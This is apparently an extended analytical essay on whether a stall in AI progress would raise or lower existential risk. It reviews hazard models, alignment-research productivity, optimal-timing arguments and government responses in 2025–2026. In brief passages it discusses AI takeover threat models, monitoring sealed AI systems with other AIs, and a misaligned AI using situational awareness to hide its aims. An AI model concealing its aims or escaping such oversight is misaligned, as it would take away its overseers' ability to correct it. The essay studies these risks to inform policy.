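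The same formula applies to a stall, where *k* is 0. Cumulative risk is then 1, which gives humanity a 37 per cent chance of surviving for ever. The chance is only 14 per cent at *k* = ½. So permanent stagnation is safer here than any rate of growth, although it is fatal in the basic model.

Similarly, if the 0.2 per cent hazard in the worked example halves every thirty years, the total risk of standing still never exceeds 8.3 per cent, however long the plateau lasts. Moving on, which carries a 10 per cent risk, is then never worthwhile. The same is true for any halving time shorter than about 36 years.

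Halving the hazard every thirty years forever would be hard. A society could start by watching for new diseases and controlling weapons better, but it is much less clear whether the improvements would continue for centuries. The hazard might rise instead if more people learned to misuse the same technology.

### Whether there is safety on the other side

In the inequality, the risk added by waiting depends on the gap between *s* and *m*. If the hazard after moving on is no lower than the hazard of standing still, waiting adds no risk. The case for moving on therefore depends on some version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea popularised by the astronomer Carl Sagan that risk is high now but will soon fall very low for those who survive.

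The philosopher David Thorstad examines this hypothesis in *High risk, low reward*. He thinks that if existential risk is high now, reducing it can have astronomical value only when the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. With a 20 per cent risk per century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of getting through a perilous period of two centuries, an 11 per cent chance for ten centuries, and about a one in 70,000 chance for fifty.

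A plateau might lengthen the perilous period. Whether this matters depends on the source of the 20 per cent risk. If it is a state risk, each extra century multiplies the chance of getting through by 0.8. If it comes mostly from inventing new things, a century of plateau adds little risk. A single figure for "risk this century" doesn't distinguish between these cases, so somebody who believes this century is very dangerous could reasonably hope for a plateau or fear one.

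Thorstad doubts that the peril will end soon. People who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and by the same reasoning, more powerful future technology should raise it further. He isn't convinced that humanity will end the peril by becoming wiser, growing rich enough to pay for safety, or settling other planets. A Mars colony would help against an asteroid, for example, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

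Thorstad's discussion of wealth concerns Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, an earlier version of the one in the later paper. That model tied risk to consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about dangers from technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends this choice on the grounds that a design harms nobody until somebody builds it. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it is robust to Thorstad's criticism.

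Thorstad also worries that societies won't pay for safety even when they should. Protection from extinction benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to provide it. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* credits a related point to Carl Shulman, who writes about existential risk. Fear of being conquered can lead countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they become. This objection is harder to answer because getting richer doesn't remove the rivalry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

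Even so, Shulman thinks the yearly risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, according to the EA Forum's *Time of perils*. The reasons listed on the EA Forum include that AI with the right goals could block threats from AI with the wrong ones, and that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. In reply to Mathers's (2025) *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed to Shulman's argument.

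Thorstad sets the AI argument aside as too large for his paper. He therefore omits the argument most relevant to a plateau, since some of Shulman's reasons for expecting safety depend on AI more advanced than today's. The more plausible a reader finds those reasons, the more they should worry that a plateau would prevent the world from becoming safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a general reply to pessimists. If advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is inevitable, so faster progress can't increase its probability. That is true over an infinite future, but people can still lose a great deal over any finite period. If the hazard after moving on were 0.3 per cent a year in the worked example, moving on would be more dangerous than standing still over every time horizon, and would bring the inevitable catastrophe forward.

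### When AI stalls and other technology doesn't

Other technologies would keep advancing during a plateau in AI. Biologists would still develop vaccines, and probably also easier ways of making pathogens, so the hazard could keep changing in either direction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their basic result covers only a perfectly balanced change in all the technologies that affect the hazard. Their proof that permanent stagnation ends in catastrophe therefore doesn't apply to a permanent plateau in AI alone.

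The remaining argument against an AI plateau is that sufficiently advanced AI would protect people from other catastrophic risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tries to quantify this. He assumes that superintelligent AI with good goals could eliminate the other risks, so each year without it leaves humanity exposed to them. But delay also gives researchers more time to work on alignment. Delay raises total risk when the other risks accumulate faster than alignment research reduces the risk from AI.

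McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. For the other risks, he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which put the chance of existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and much lower for natural pandemics and other natural disasters. Together, these state risks come to about 0.003 per cent a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly reduction in risk from alignment research. McAleese calculates that if these were the only risks of waiting, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much added risk.

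The larger danger comes from other new technologies. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers caused by humans, and 1 in 50 from the remaining human-made dangers. McAleese combines these into about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. People might face only the risk from AI if superintelligence comes first and goes well, but if it comes last, they face the other risks without its help and then the risk from AI as well. McAleese therefore suggests that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if the risks from other new technologies add up to more than the risk from AI.

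But a delay changes both risks a year at a time, so comparing their totals is misleading. Spread over a century, 8 per cent is about 0.08 per cent a year, or about a twelfth of the one percentage point by which McAleese expects a year of alignment research to reduce AI risk. On his numbers, delay reduces total risk even if the other dangers are as large as the danger from AI. This no longer holds if the other risks are concentrated in the next few years, or if alignment research slows to less than a twelfth of the assumed pace. McAleese expects diminishing returns eventually and advises against delays of hundreds of years.

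These figures cover only existential risk. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild, so the chance of a catastrophe on that scale is higher than Ord's 1 in 1,000. If stronger AI would have prevented such a war, waiting would also do more harm than these figures suggest. But even an AI with good goals might not prevent one, because it would have to be powerful enough to stop governments from fighting, and they would have to let it.

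The result depends mostly on the estimate of one percentage point a year, which McAleese himself calls very uncertain. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and steady progress, it implies that researchers would need about fifty years to solve alignment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and Bostrom's 2026 paper on the optimal timing of superintelligence treat the pace of safety progress more carefully. A plateau changes that pace as well as the time available, because researchers would have to study the same systems year after year.

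## What extra time is worth for alignment research

McAleese's result depended on a guess that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It overlaps with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and with testing models for dangerous behaviour. "Safety research" covers all three. Safety productivity is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard of AI systems.

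Extra time makes AI systems safer only if people use it for alignment research, and only as fast as that research progresses. If the research makes no progress, ten more years with the same models mean ten more years of exposure to their risks, and the models are no safer at the end.

### What a year of research might buy

The economist Li Gan builds a model around this unknown number in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, a single AI developer starts with an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and works towards one that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

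The developer divides its compute (its chips and data centres) among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 45 per cent serves customers, 50 per cent goes into building stronger models and 5 per cent into safety, while the total doubles every six months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the hazard:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

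The state hazard comes from running the current model, and the step hazard from building a stronger one. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at the usual 5 per cent share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

Adding compute to safety research speeds up learning less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since developers learn from studying the models they already run, and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Under these assumptions, if a developer moved all its compute into safety, safety would have 20 times as much, but learning would be only 2.74 times as fast.

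Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay. The ceiling is a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe per month for three companies combined. No milestone may come more than a year late, because a foreign rival might otherwise catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. Even if the developer uses all its compute for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. That fits within the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus the year's delay). But if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan supposes, no policy can meet both limits.

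Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay", which requires productivity only 21 per cent above this minimum. For a year, the developer stops building stronger models and puts all its compute into safety. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so following that path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

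This policy meets both guarantees as long as productivity is at least 69 per cent of the scenario's value. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for full-speed development even at the scenario's higher productivity. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. A regulator with enough evidence to rule out productivity below the scenario's value could choose a version in which customers lose only 4.1 per cent.

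These numbers are much less reliable than they look. Gan takes the main ones from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The forecasters offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain. They supposed that full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover, and that strict safety rules could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent.

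Gan treats those rules as a twelve-month pause and works backwards to the research productivity needed for such a reduction. The figure of 8.3 per cent a month therefore comes from somebody's judgement about what a year is worth, not from any measurement. Gan also notes that surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of 5 to 10 per cent, far below 75 per cent.

The model is still useful for seeing what matters during a stall. In its pause scenarios, how the developer redirects its compute has a large effect on learning. The last column of the table is calculated from the scenario's productivity.

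| What happens to compute when progress stops | Speed of safety learning | Later hazard removed in one year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 times normal | 40% |
| The shares stay as they were | Normal | 64% |
| Capability research's share goes to safety | 2.16 times normal | 89% |

In a technical plateau, the middle row seems most likely, at least at first. Developers would still be looking for a way past the barrier, so they would have no obvious reason to give their research compute to anyone else.

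### Early time and late time

Gan's main scenario treats every month of safety research as equally productive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects the pace to change a great deal. Until the dangerous system can be built, researchers make moderate progress by studying weaker precursors with methods they hope will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it in confinement, watch how it fails as they slowly raise its capabilities, and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to bring weeks or months of very rapid progress, then fast progress for perhaps a year. As the easy problems run out, progress falls back to roughly its earlier pace for several years and then becomes very slow.

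He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the dangerous system, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

Time at that stage also gives researchers more information. In one version of the model, they don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly as they improve it. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

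If Bostrom is right, the value of a plateau depends heavily on where it begins. Researchers would make only moderate progress during a stall well below the dangerous level, because they would be studying precursors of the dangerous systems. If the stall came just below that level, they could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, with help from highly capable AI, so each year would be worth more. Most of the benefit would come in the first few years. A fifty-year plateau would be worth far less than ten times as much as a five-year one, since researchers would spend most of it on problems they had failed to solve in the first decade.

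The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is worth more later, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and government. It criticises one of its own proposals, fixed limits on the compute that companies may use for capability research, for adding most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels.

A plateau close to the dangerous level would help alignment research more than an earlier one, but it would also be more dangerous to live through. Bostrom expects that systems this capable could spread the ability to make biological weapons, make swarms of autonomous drones possible, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war.

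Gan tests the preference for late time and finds that it needs stronger assumptions than one might think. In the basic scenario, the best time for a year's pause is right at the start, because what researchers learn then protects people from every later model. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting is clearly better only if research becomes more productive and half of the early knowledge also goes out of date. The best pause then begins in the tenth month and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. But the model starts on the day AI has fully automated software engineering, so the result favours pausing soon after that point and is little evidence about a stall years before it.

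Neither Bostrom nor Gan has data on how fast safety research will go at each stage, so the burst of progress is an assumption. It is plausible because engineers usually learn more from a machine they can take apart than from a sketch of it.

### When waiting stops paying

Damon Binder worked out in 2021 when delay stops improving humanity's chances, and Bostrom summarises the result. Let *P* be the chance that superintelligence would be safe if somebody built it today, and let *r* be the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity first. To reach a good future, humanity has to survive until the launch and the launch has to go well, so the chance of success after waiting *t* years is

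e^(−*rt*) × *P*(*t*)

The probability of survival shrinks by a fraction *r* each year, so the product grows only while *P* grows by a larger fraction than *r*. Waiting should stop when the two fractions are equal. This applies the inequality from the previous section to one short delay at a time, assuming for simplicity that a successful launch ends all risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence would carry a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe today and that other dangers add 0.1 per cent a year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, total risk is lowest after a wait of about 38 years, when the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. If research removes only a hundredth each year, the best wait is about 170 years, and the AI risk is still 9 per cent by then. If it removes a thousandth, waiting does not lower total risk. Bostrom finds the same pattern in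 his own model: the longest waits make sense when progress is fairly slow but not negligible.

A plateau could move the world from the first case towards the second as researchers run out of things to learn from the same systems. Each extra year would still help, but less, and more of the danger would remain when progress resumed.

Bostrom himself usually recommends much shorter waits, because he asks what would give people alive today the longest and best lives, not what would best protect humanity's long-run survival. These people have about forty years left on average, and he supposes that safe superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400. The yearly risk of waiting is then their ordinary chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5 per cent, far above the yearly chance that humanity ends. With the same 50 per cent starting risk, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each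 year, his basic formula gives a wait of about nine years, after which launching would still carry a 19 per cent risk of killing everyone. When the goal was humanity's survival, the same assumptions gave a wait of 38 years and a risk under 1 per cent.

Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this hard to excuse, especially because Bostrom's earlier work so strongly emphasized people who might live in the far future. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a gamble. Readers who share these objections can still accept Bostrom's account of how safety research speeds up and slows down, since it doesn't depend on whose lives count.

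The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, gives future people a lot of weight. He puts existential risk from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year, and the average person's chance of dying at 0.75 per cent a year. He concludes that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose survival one counts. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years". McAleese's guess of a one-point reduction per year would meet this threshold.

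Some people who want to restrain AI ask for something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. Carlsmith replies that other dangers keep accumulating in the meantime, so a standard that high could lead to more deaths than it prevents. He also worries that AI may be raising the risk of a biological catastrophe, which would make each year of waiting more dangerous.

### Learning from models that stand still

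All of this assumes that researchers can make good use of the extra time. Nora Belrose disputed that assumption in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She was arguing against a government-imposed pause, but her argument would apply to any stall.

Belrose argued that alignment depends on a feedback loop in which researchers watch what a model does, work out what is wrong, and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well, so they would have had little left to correct. She also pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They produced theory, philosophical argument and a few toy experiments, much of which she considered useless or misleading. She expected a pause to bring another such "winter", in which plausible but false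 ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

The history is the strongest part of Belrose's argument, but a plateau that began now would differ from the period before 2020. Researchers then had no capable general system to work on, whereas now they would have the models of 2026 and could run as many experiments on them as they could afford. Belrose's argument therefore also requires that researchers soon exhaust what they can learn from a given generation of models.

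Bostrom expects research on a single system to become very slow, but only after several years. Haggstrom points to growing evidence that today's models are beginning to understand their own situation, an ability that could one day help a misaligned AI hide its aims. If they are, researchers could use a plateau of a few years to study that ability while it is still weak.

It is less clear how much of what researchers learned in the extra time would protect against stronger models. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start, with the freed research compute going to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent if everything researchers learn stays useful. If half of it is lost by the time the final model arrives, the chance falls only to about 31 per cent. That is still a large reduction, but it depends on the same guess about productivity, and the loss could be much greater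 if the next advance came from a different kind of AI.

Carlsmith agrees with Belrose that alignment researchers need real systems to work on, and builds his case for restraint around that need. He thinks any slowdown that can't last for decades should mainly aim to allow this research, and expects AI to do much of it because human researchers are scarce and slow. He would have developers stop at each new level of capability until they meet a safety standard, rather than pause once for a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* also treats the extra time as a benefit, but one that a pause at an arbitrary date wastes. It prefers a "surgical pause" that takes account of researchers' need for advanced models.

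Nobody can choose when a technical plateau begins. It might begin at a capability level that is useful for alignment researchers to study, or at one that isn't, and it would give them one long pause instead of a series of short ones. Stronger models developed afterward would still need their own period of study, and companies might not allow one if they rushed to make up for lost years.

### Who would do the research

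The value of a stall also depends on how many people and how much money go into safety while it lasts. Optimistically, if larger training runs stopped being worthwhile, companies would have spare researchers and chips, and might use some of them to make existing models more reliable, which customers want anyway. In Gan's scenario, moving all research compute to safety would raise the share of the hazard removed in a year from 64 to 89 per cent.

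Companies might equally well use the chips to earn money. The AI Futures Project suggests a law that would make companies under government limits reserve perhaps 25 per cent of their compute for safety research. Since an inspector can't easily tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish nearly all of the code and results. A company that used the reserved compute to build stronger models would then be paying for advances that its competitors got free. An enforced halt could include a rule like this, but a technical plateau leaves the choice to the companies.

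If investors withdrew, safety research could shrink too, because much of it happens inside AI companies and runs on the same chips as their other work. Gan's model can't capture this, because the rate of learning in it depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. In the model, a company that lost nine tenths of its chips but kept safety's share the same would learn as fast as before, which is hard to believe.

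However, less money would not necessarily make the eventual AI more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner in expectation, but it can raise or lower the chance of disaster once it arrives. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases the risk, because each firm spends a larger fraction of its share on speed. A crash that left only two or three developers might therefore reduce the risk a little, provided the survivors felt less pressure to race. These results are theoretical, and nobody has tested them on a real slump.

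Public attitudes would probably matter too. Bostrom's list of ways that efforts to stop AI could do harm includes a pause that comes too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse another one when they need it. It also includes warnings that go unheeded without any disaster following, which would discredit the people who gave them. A natural stall could have much the same effect. After five years without progress in AI capabilities, safety researchers seeking funding would have to explain why AI still couldn't take over the world as predicted, and donors might reasonably choose to fund malaria prevention instead.

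Most of Bostrom's other worries concern pauses that somebody has to design and enforce. Bad rules might produce paperwork without reducing the real risks. Development might move to secret programmes, to less careful countries or, if the rules exempt national security, to the military. Enforcing a worldwide ban might push governments towards totalitarianism, and a ban meant to last a few years might never end. A technical plateau avoids nearly all of these problems because it needs no enforcement. But it also arrives without anybody having decided how to use the time, and on Gan's numbers that decision determines whether a year removes 40 or 89 per cent of the later hazard.

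## What governments do when progress seems to stop

A stall would give both governments and researchers more time. Drafting a law, staffing a regulator and negotiating a treaty each take years, and a rule written for one generation of AI may be out of date before it takes effect. If AI stopped advancing, governments could catch up. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of national security law, argued that more time would let officials prepare properly, in reply to a forecast that general intelligence might be only a few years away. It said that nobody could develop enough new safety measures on that schedule. Officials could also justify almost anything that got their own country to general intelligence first, from nationalising laboratories to banning certain models.

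Whether they would is another matter. A government can also spend ten quiet years thinking about something else.

### Time without attention

The policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expected a plateau to make governments complacent. While AI advances, he argued, politicians keep seeing new products and new ways to cause harm. During a plateau they see few of either, so they become less interested in regulation.

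Like Bostrom, Leicht expected unfulfilled warnings to discredit the people who gave them, so that politicians would distrust those people's old and new proposals. Meanwhile, companies that want growth to return press governments to remove the safety rules they blame for holding back innovation. So governments prepare least during a plateau, even though preparation is easiest then because the systems they need to understand aren't changing.

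One weakness in this argument is that a country that grows complacent during a stall can still end up better prepared than it would have been without one. Suppose a country would have five years to prepare for dangerous AI and does one unit of preparation a year. A ten-year stall at a fifth of that pace adds two units, for a total of seven instead of five. The stall leaves the country worse off only if it destroys some of the preparation that already exists, because laws are repealed, staff leave, or nobody listens to the experts when progress resumes. Leicht's points about discredit and lobbying explain how that could happen. He also expected progress to resume faster than before, because cheap computing power would have accumulated during the stall.

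His remedy was for advocates to hedge their forecasts and openly mention the possibility of a plateau, and for governments to build general capacity. By this he meant officials with the expertise, access and tools to monitor whatever AI exists, supported by outside researchers and testing companies. A rule justified by the claim that the next language model will help terrorists looks foolish if the next model doesn't. Safeguards designed for one kind of AI may not suit another, but officials who know how to test models can learn to test a new kind.

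### The false stall of August 2025

The closest thing to a test came when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a great leap, but the improvement was modest and the launch was messy. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that the model fell exactly on METR's existing trend, so progress had not slowed. The episode is therefore evidence only of what officials do when they believe progress has stalled, not of what happens in a real stall.

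Their words fit Leicht's prediction well. Within days David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Most of his evidence was about competition. Five American companies had models of similar quality, so no single one seemed about to take control. The companies could also be this close while all five were advancing quickly, and Sacks added that the situation could change. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent general intelligence "effectively proven wrong".

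The mood in the industry changed too. In January, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by late August he was saying the term wasn't useful.

Signs of the discrediting that Leicht had predicted also appeared. His *Bubble Politics*, written after the launch, reports that policymakers were already asking whether GPT-5 was a flop and what that meant for AI. When a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which general intelligence arrives in 2027, moved his forecast to a later date, Krishnan complained publicly, as Marcus recounts in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. By then Leicht had given up on hedging, because he thought sceptics would treat it as further proof of a collapse. He advised advocates whose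 forecasts had depended on rapid progress to keep quiet for a while if the market crashed, and to return when the conversation picked up.

What governments did fits this pattern less well. That August, the Consumer Technology Association urged Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, to oppose five AI bills, including SB 53, which concerned the most advanced models. OpenAI suggested that California treat it as complying with state law because it had signed a European code of practice. But companies also lobby against such bills when AI is advancing quickly, and this time they failed to stop the main one. On 29 September, about seven weeks after GPT-5 came out, Newsom signed SB 53, which his office presented as a way to protect the public while still encouraging innovation (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence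 industry*, 2025).

The federal retreat from safety began long before GPT-5. President Trump revoked his predecessor's rules on safety testing on the first day of his term. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The G7's statement on AI that summer didn't include the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

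Some members of Congress were worried about AI before GPT-5 came out in August. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing at which one Republican said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. Zvi's *AI #123* reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Officials talked about AI differently after GPT-5's release, but it is hard to find a law or institution that they abandoned because of it.

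### The scare of 2026

After ordering federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, the White House was still asking Congress for a single national standard in March 2026. Within about two months, it was planning to inspect new models before their release.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding ways to break into software. Anthropic had given it to about 50 companies and wanted to extend access to 120, but the White House opposed this on security grounds. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their own models.

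On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that allows developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. He had postponed an earlier ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Officials must use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are advanced enough for the order to cover. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

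Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and didn't let them return until 1 July. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

In July Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to negotiate this "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

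More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each company feared losing ground if it slowed down alone.

### Progress, or what comes with it

At first sight, the two years support Leicht. Officials relaxed when progress seemed to stop and became alarmed when it was clearly fast. The same president was in office throughout, so a change of party can't explain the federal government's reversal.

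But AI was advancing quickly in February 2025 too, when Vance mocked the people who worried about it, so rapid progress alone evidently wasn't enough to persuade the administration. One particular AI ability, which threatened the computers of the administration's own agencies, seems to have changed its mind. If so, the first step of Leicht's argument should be amended to say that officials pay attention to dangers they can recognise, and that progress matters mainly because it supplies new examples.

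Incidents can also prompt governments to act. In the same week that commentators were calling GPT-5 a disappointment, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta over an internal document that permitted its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The investigation did not depend on AI capabilities advancing. According to Fortune (2026), an incident also seems to have spread the alarm behind the employees' petition a year later, but that incident came during a summer of rapid progress, and the two causes are hard to separate.

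Concerns about jobs and electricity also give politicians reason to respond to AI. The hosts of ChinaTalk told Leicht that AI had become far more prominent in politics within six months, and pointed to protests against data centres as one sign. They also discussed with him how even a little unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics. Platformer reported that the backlash against data centres was setting the administration against its own voters. The November 2026 midterm elections added to the pressure, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale.

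Most of these pressures would continue during a plateau. Companies would keep adopting existing models, some workers would lose their jobs, and chatbots would still occasionally do something appalling. A stall might therefore reduce political interest in AI less than Leicht expected, especially if capabilities stalled at their late-2026 level, with models already able to break into important software.

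That interest might settle on other issues, though. When Congress was considering rules for chatbots in spring 2026, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* warned that passing them could let politicians say they had acted while cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and existential risk stayed stuck in partisan gridlock. Leicht similarly worried in 2025 that a market crash would make it easier for populists to dismiss serious claims about AI and campaign on a general hostility to technology companies. A country could therefore pass many AI laws during a plateau without becoming better prepared for a system that nobody can switch off.

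This evidence can't establish how large the effect is. There has been only one apparent stall, and new models soon showed that it wasn't real. The evidence also comes mostly from one country, and we can infer very little from it about what governments would do in the fifth year of a real plateau. The California law does show that reports of a stall needn't stop a legislature that has already done most of the work on a bill.

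### What survives a quiet period

The events of 2026 also support one part of the hopeful argument, that governments act badly when they hurry. Within a few weeks the administration postponed an order, signed a voluntary one, and then used an export law to keep models off the market. Fortune described the policy environment as chaotic. Critics cited by Platformer feared that officials would use their power over releases to censor models or extract favours from companies. Lawfare had given a similar warning, that a short deadline would let national security agencies justify nearly anything.

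A stall would make governments less hurried, but they might later need whatever capacity to oversee AI they had kept. The best evidence for Leicht's remedy comes from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. Less than a year later, the administration turned to this office to review new models. Trump had cancelled the previous president's testing rules in a day, but the office and some of its expertise remained when he wanted testing again.

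This case suggests that capacity survives political neglect better than rules do, but it covers only one office during one short lull. An agency left without money for ten years might be less useful.

A law that builds government capacity can also limit regulation. In June 2026 Leicht supported a federal bill because it would start to create the institutions that Washington lacks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* objected that the bill would also stop states from strengthening their own laws on frontier AI, although Congress had passed nothing comparable. Someone who expects a long stall might find that trade more attractive, since the new institutions would have years to mature, but if Congress lost interest, states could not tighten the rules themselves.

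### Delay on purpose

Some people want to slow AI down deliberately, and they have planned in much more detail how to use the time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation in the form of a story. When it released the plan, the group explained that the United States and China make a deal to postpone superintelligence to 2040, and that it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

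Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones. They would move the existing chips to data centres that each side can inspect, so that neither has to trust the other. Companies would keep developing AI there under a ceiling on capability, which both governments would raise together. The governments would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts.

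Most of the reduction in risk comes from this pause. Very large numbers of AI systems study alignment inside sealed data centres, while other AI systems and human monitors watch them. Researchers go further only when they are very sure that the systems are safe. Companies also have to reveal nearly everything about their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* that outsiders should be able to "check the AI company's homework".

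The plan can also work for only a limited time. Treaties can collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did within a few years. The group estimates that a government that hid the missing 1.5 per cent of chips could build a dangerously powerful AI after a little more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train such an AI on equipment that no inspector would notice. A technical plateau would relieve some of these pressures, because it would also stop anyone who cheated. But it would provide expert-level systems to do the research only if AI had reached that level before the plateau began.

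A critic who replied to the announcement doubted that controlling data centres would be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm that makes a small machine dangerous. The critic wanted penalties for spreading such ideas. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter measures if governments would support them. The group's alternative, Plan S, would aim for a much longer delay.

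The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, prefers an enforced halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its technical governance team, proposes that governments start by building an "off switch", the laws, inspectors and technical tools they would need to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. They could use it first to deal with any emergency, then to pause development for months or years, and finally to maintain a moratorium that might last decades.

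MIRI explains more clearly how to obtain the time than how to use it. Researchers would use the moratorium to develop a science of how AI systems work and what goals they acquire. MIRI suggests that a single international project might then resume development, but largely leaves that question for later and lists "not a complete strategy" among the plan's drawbacks.

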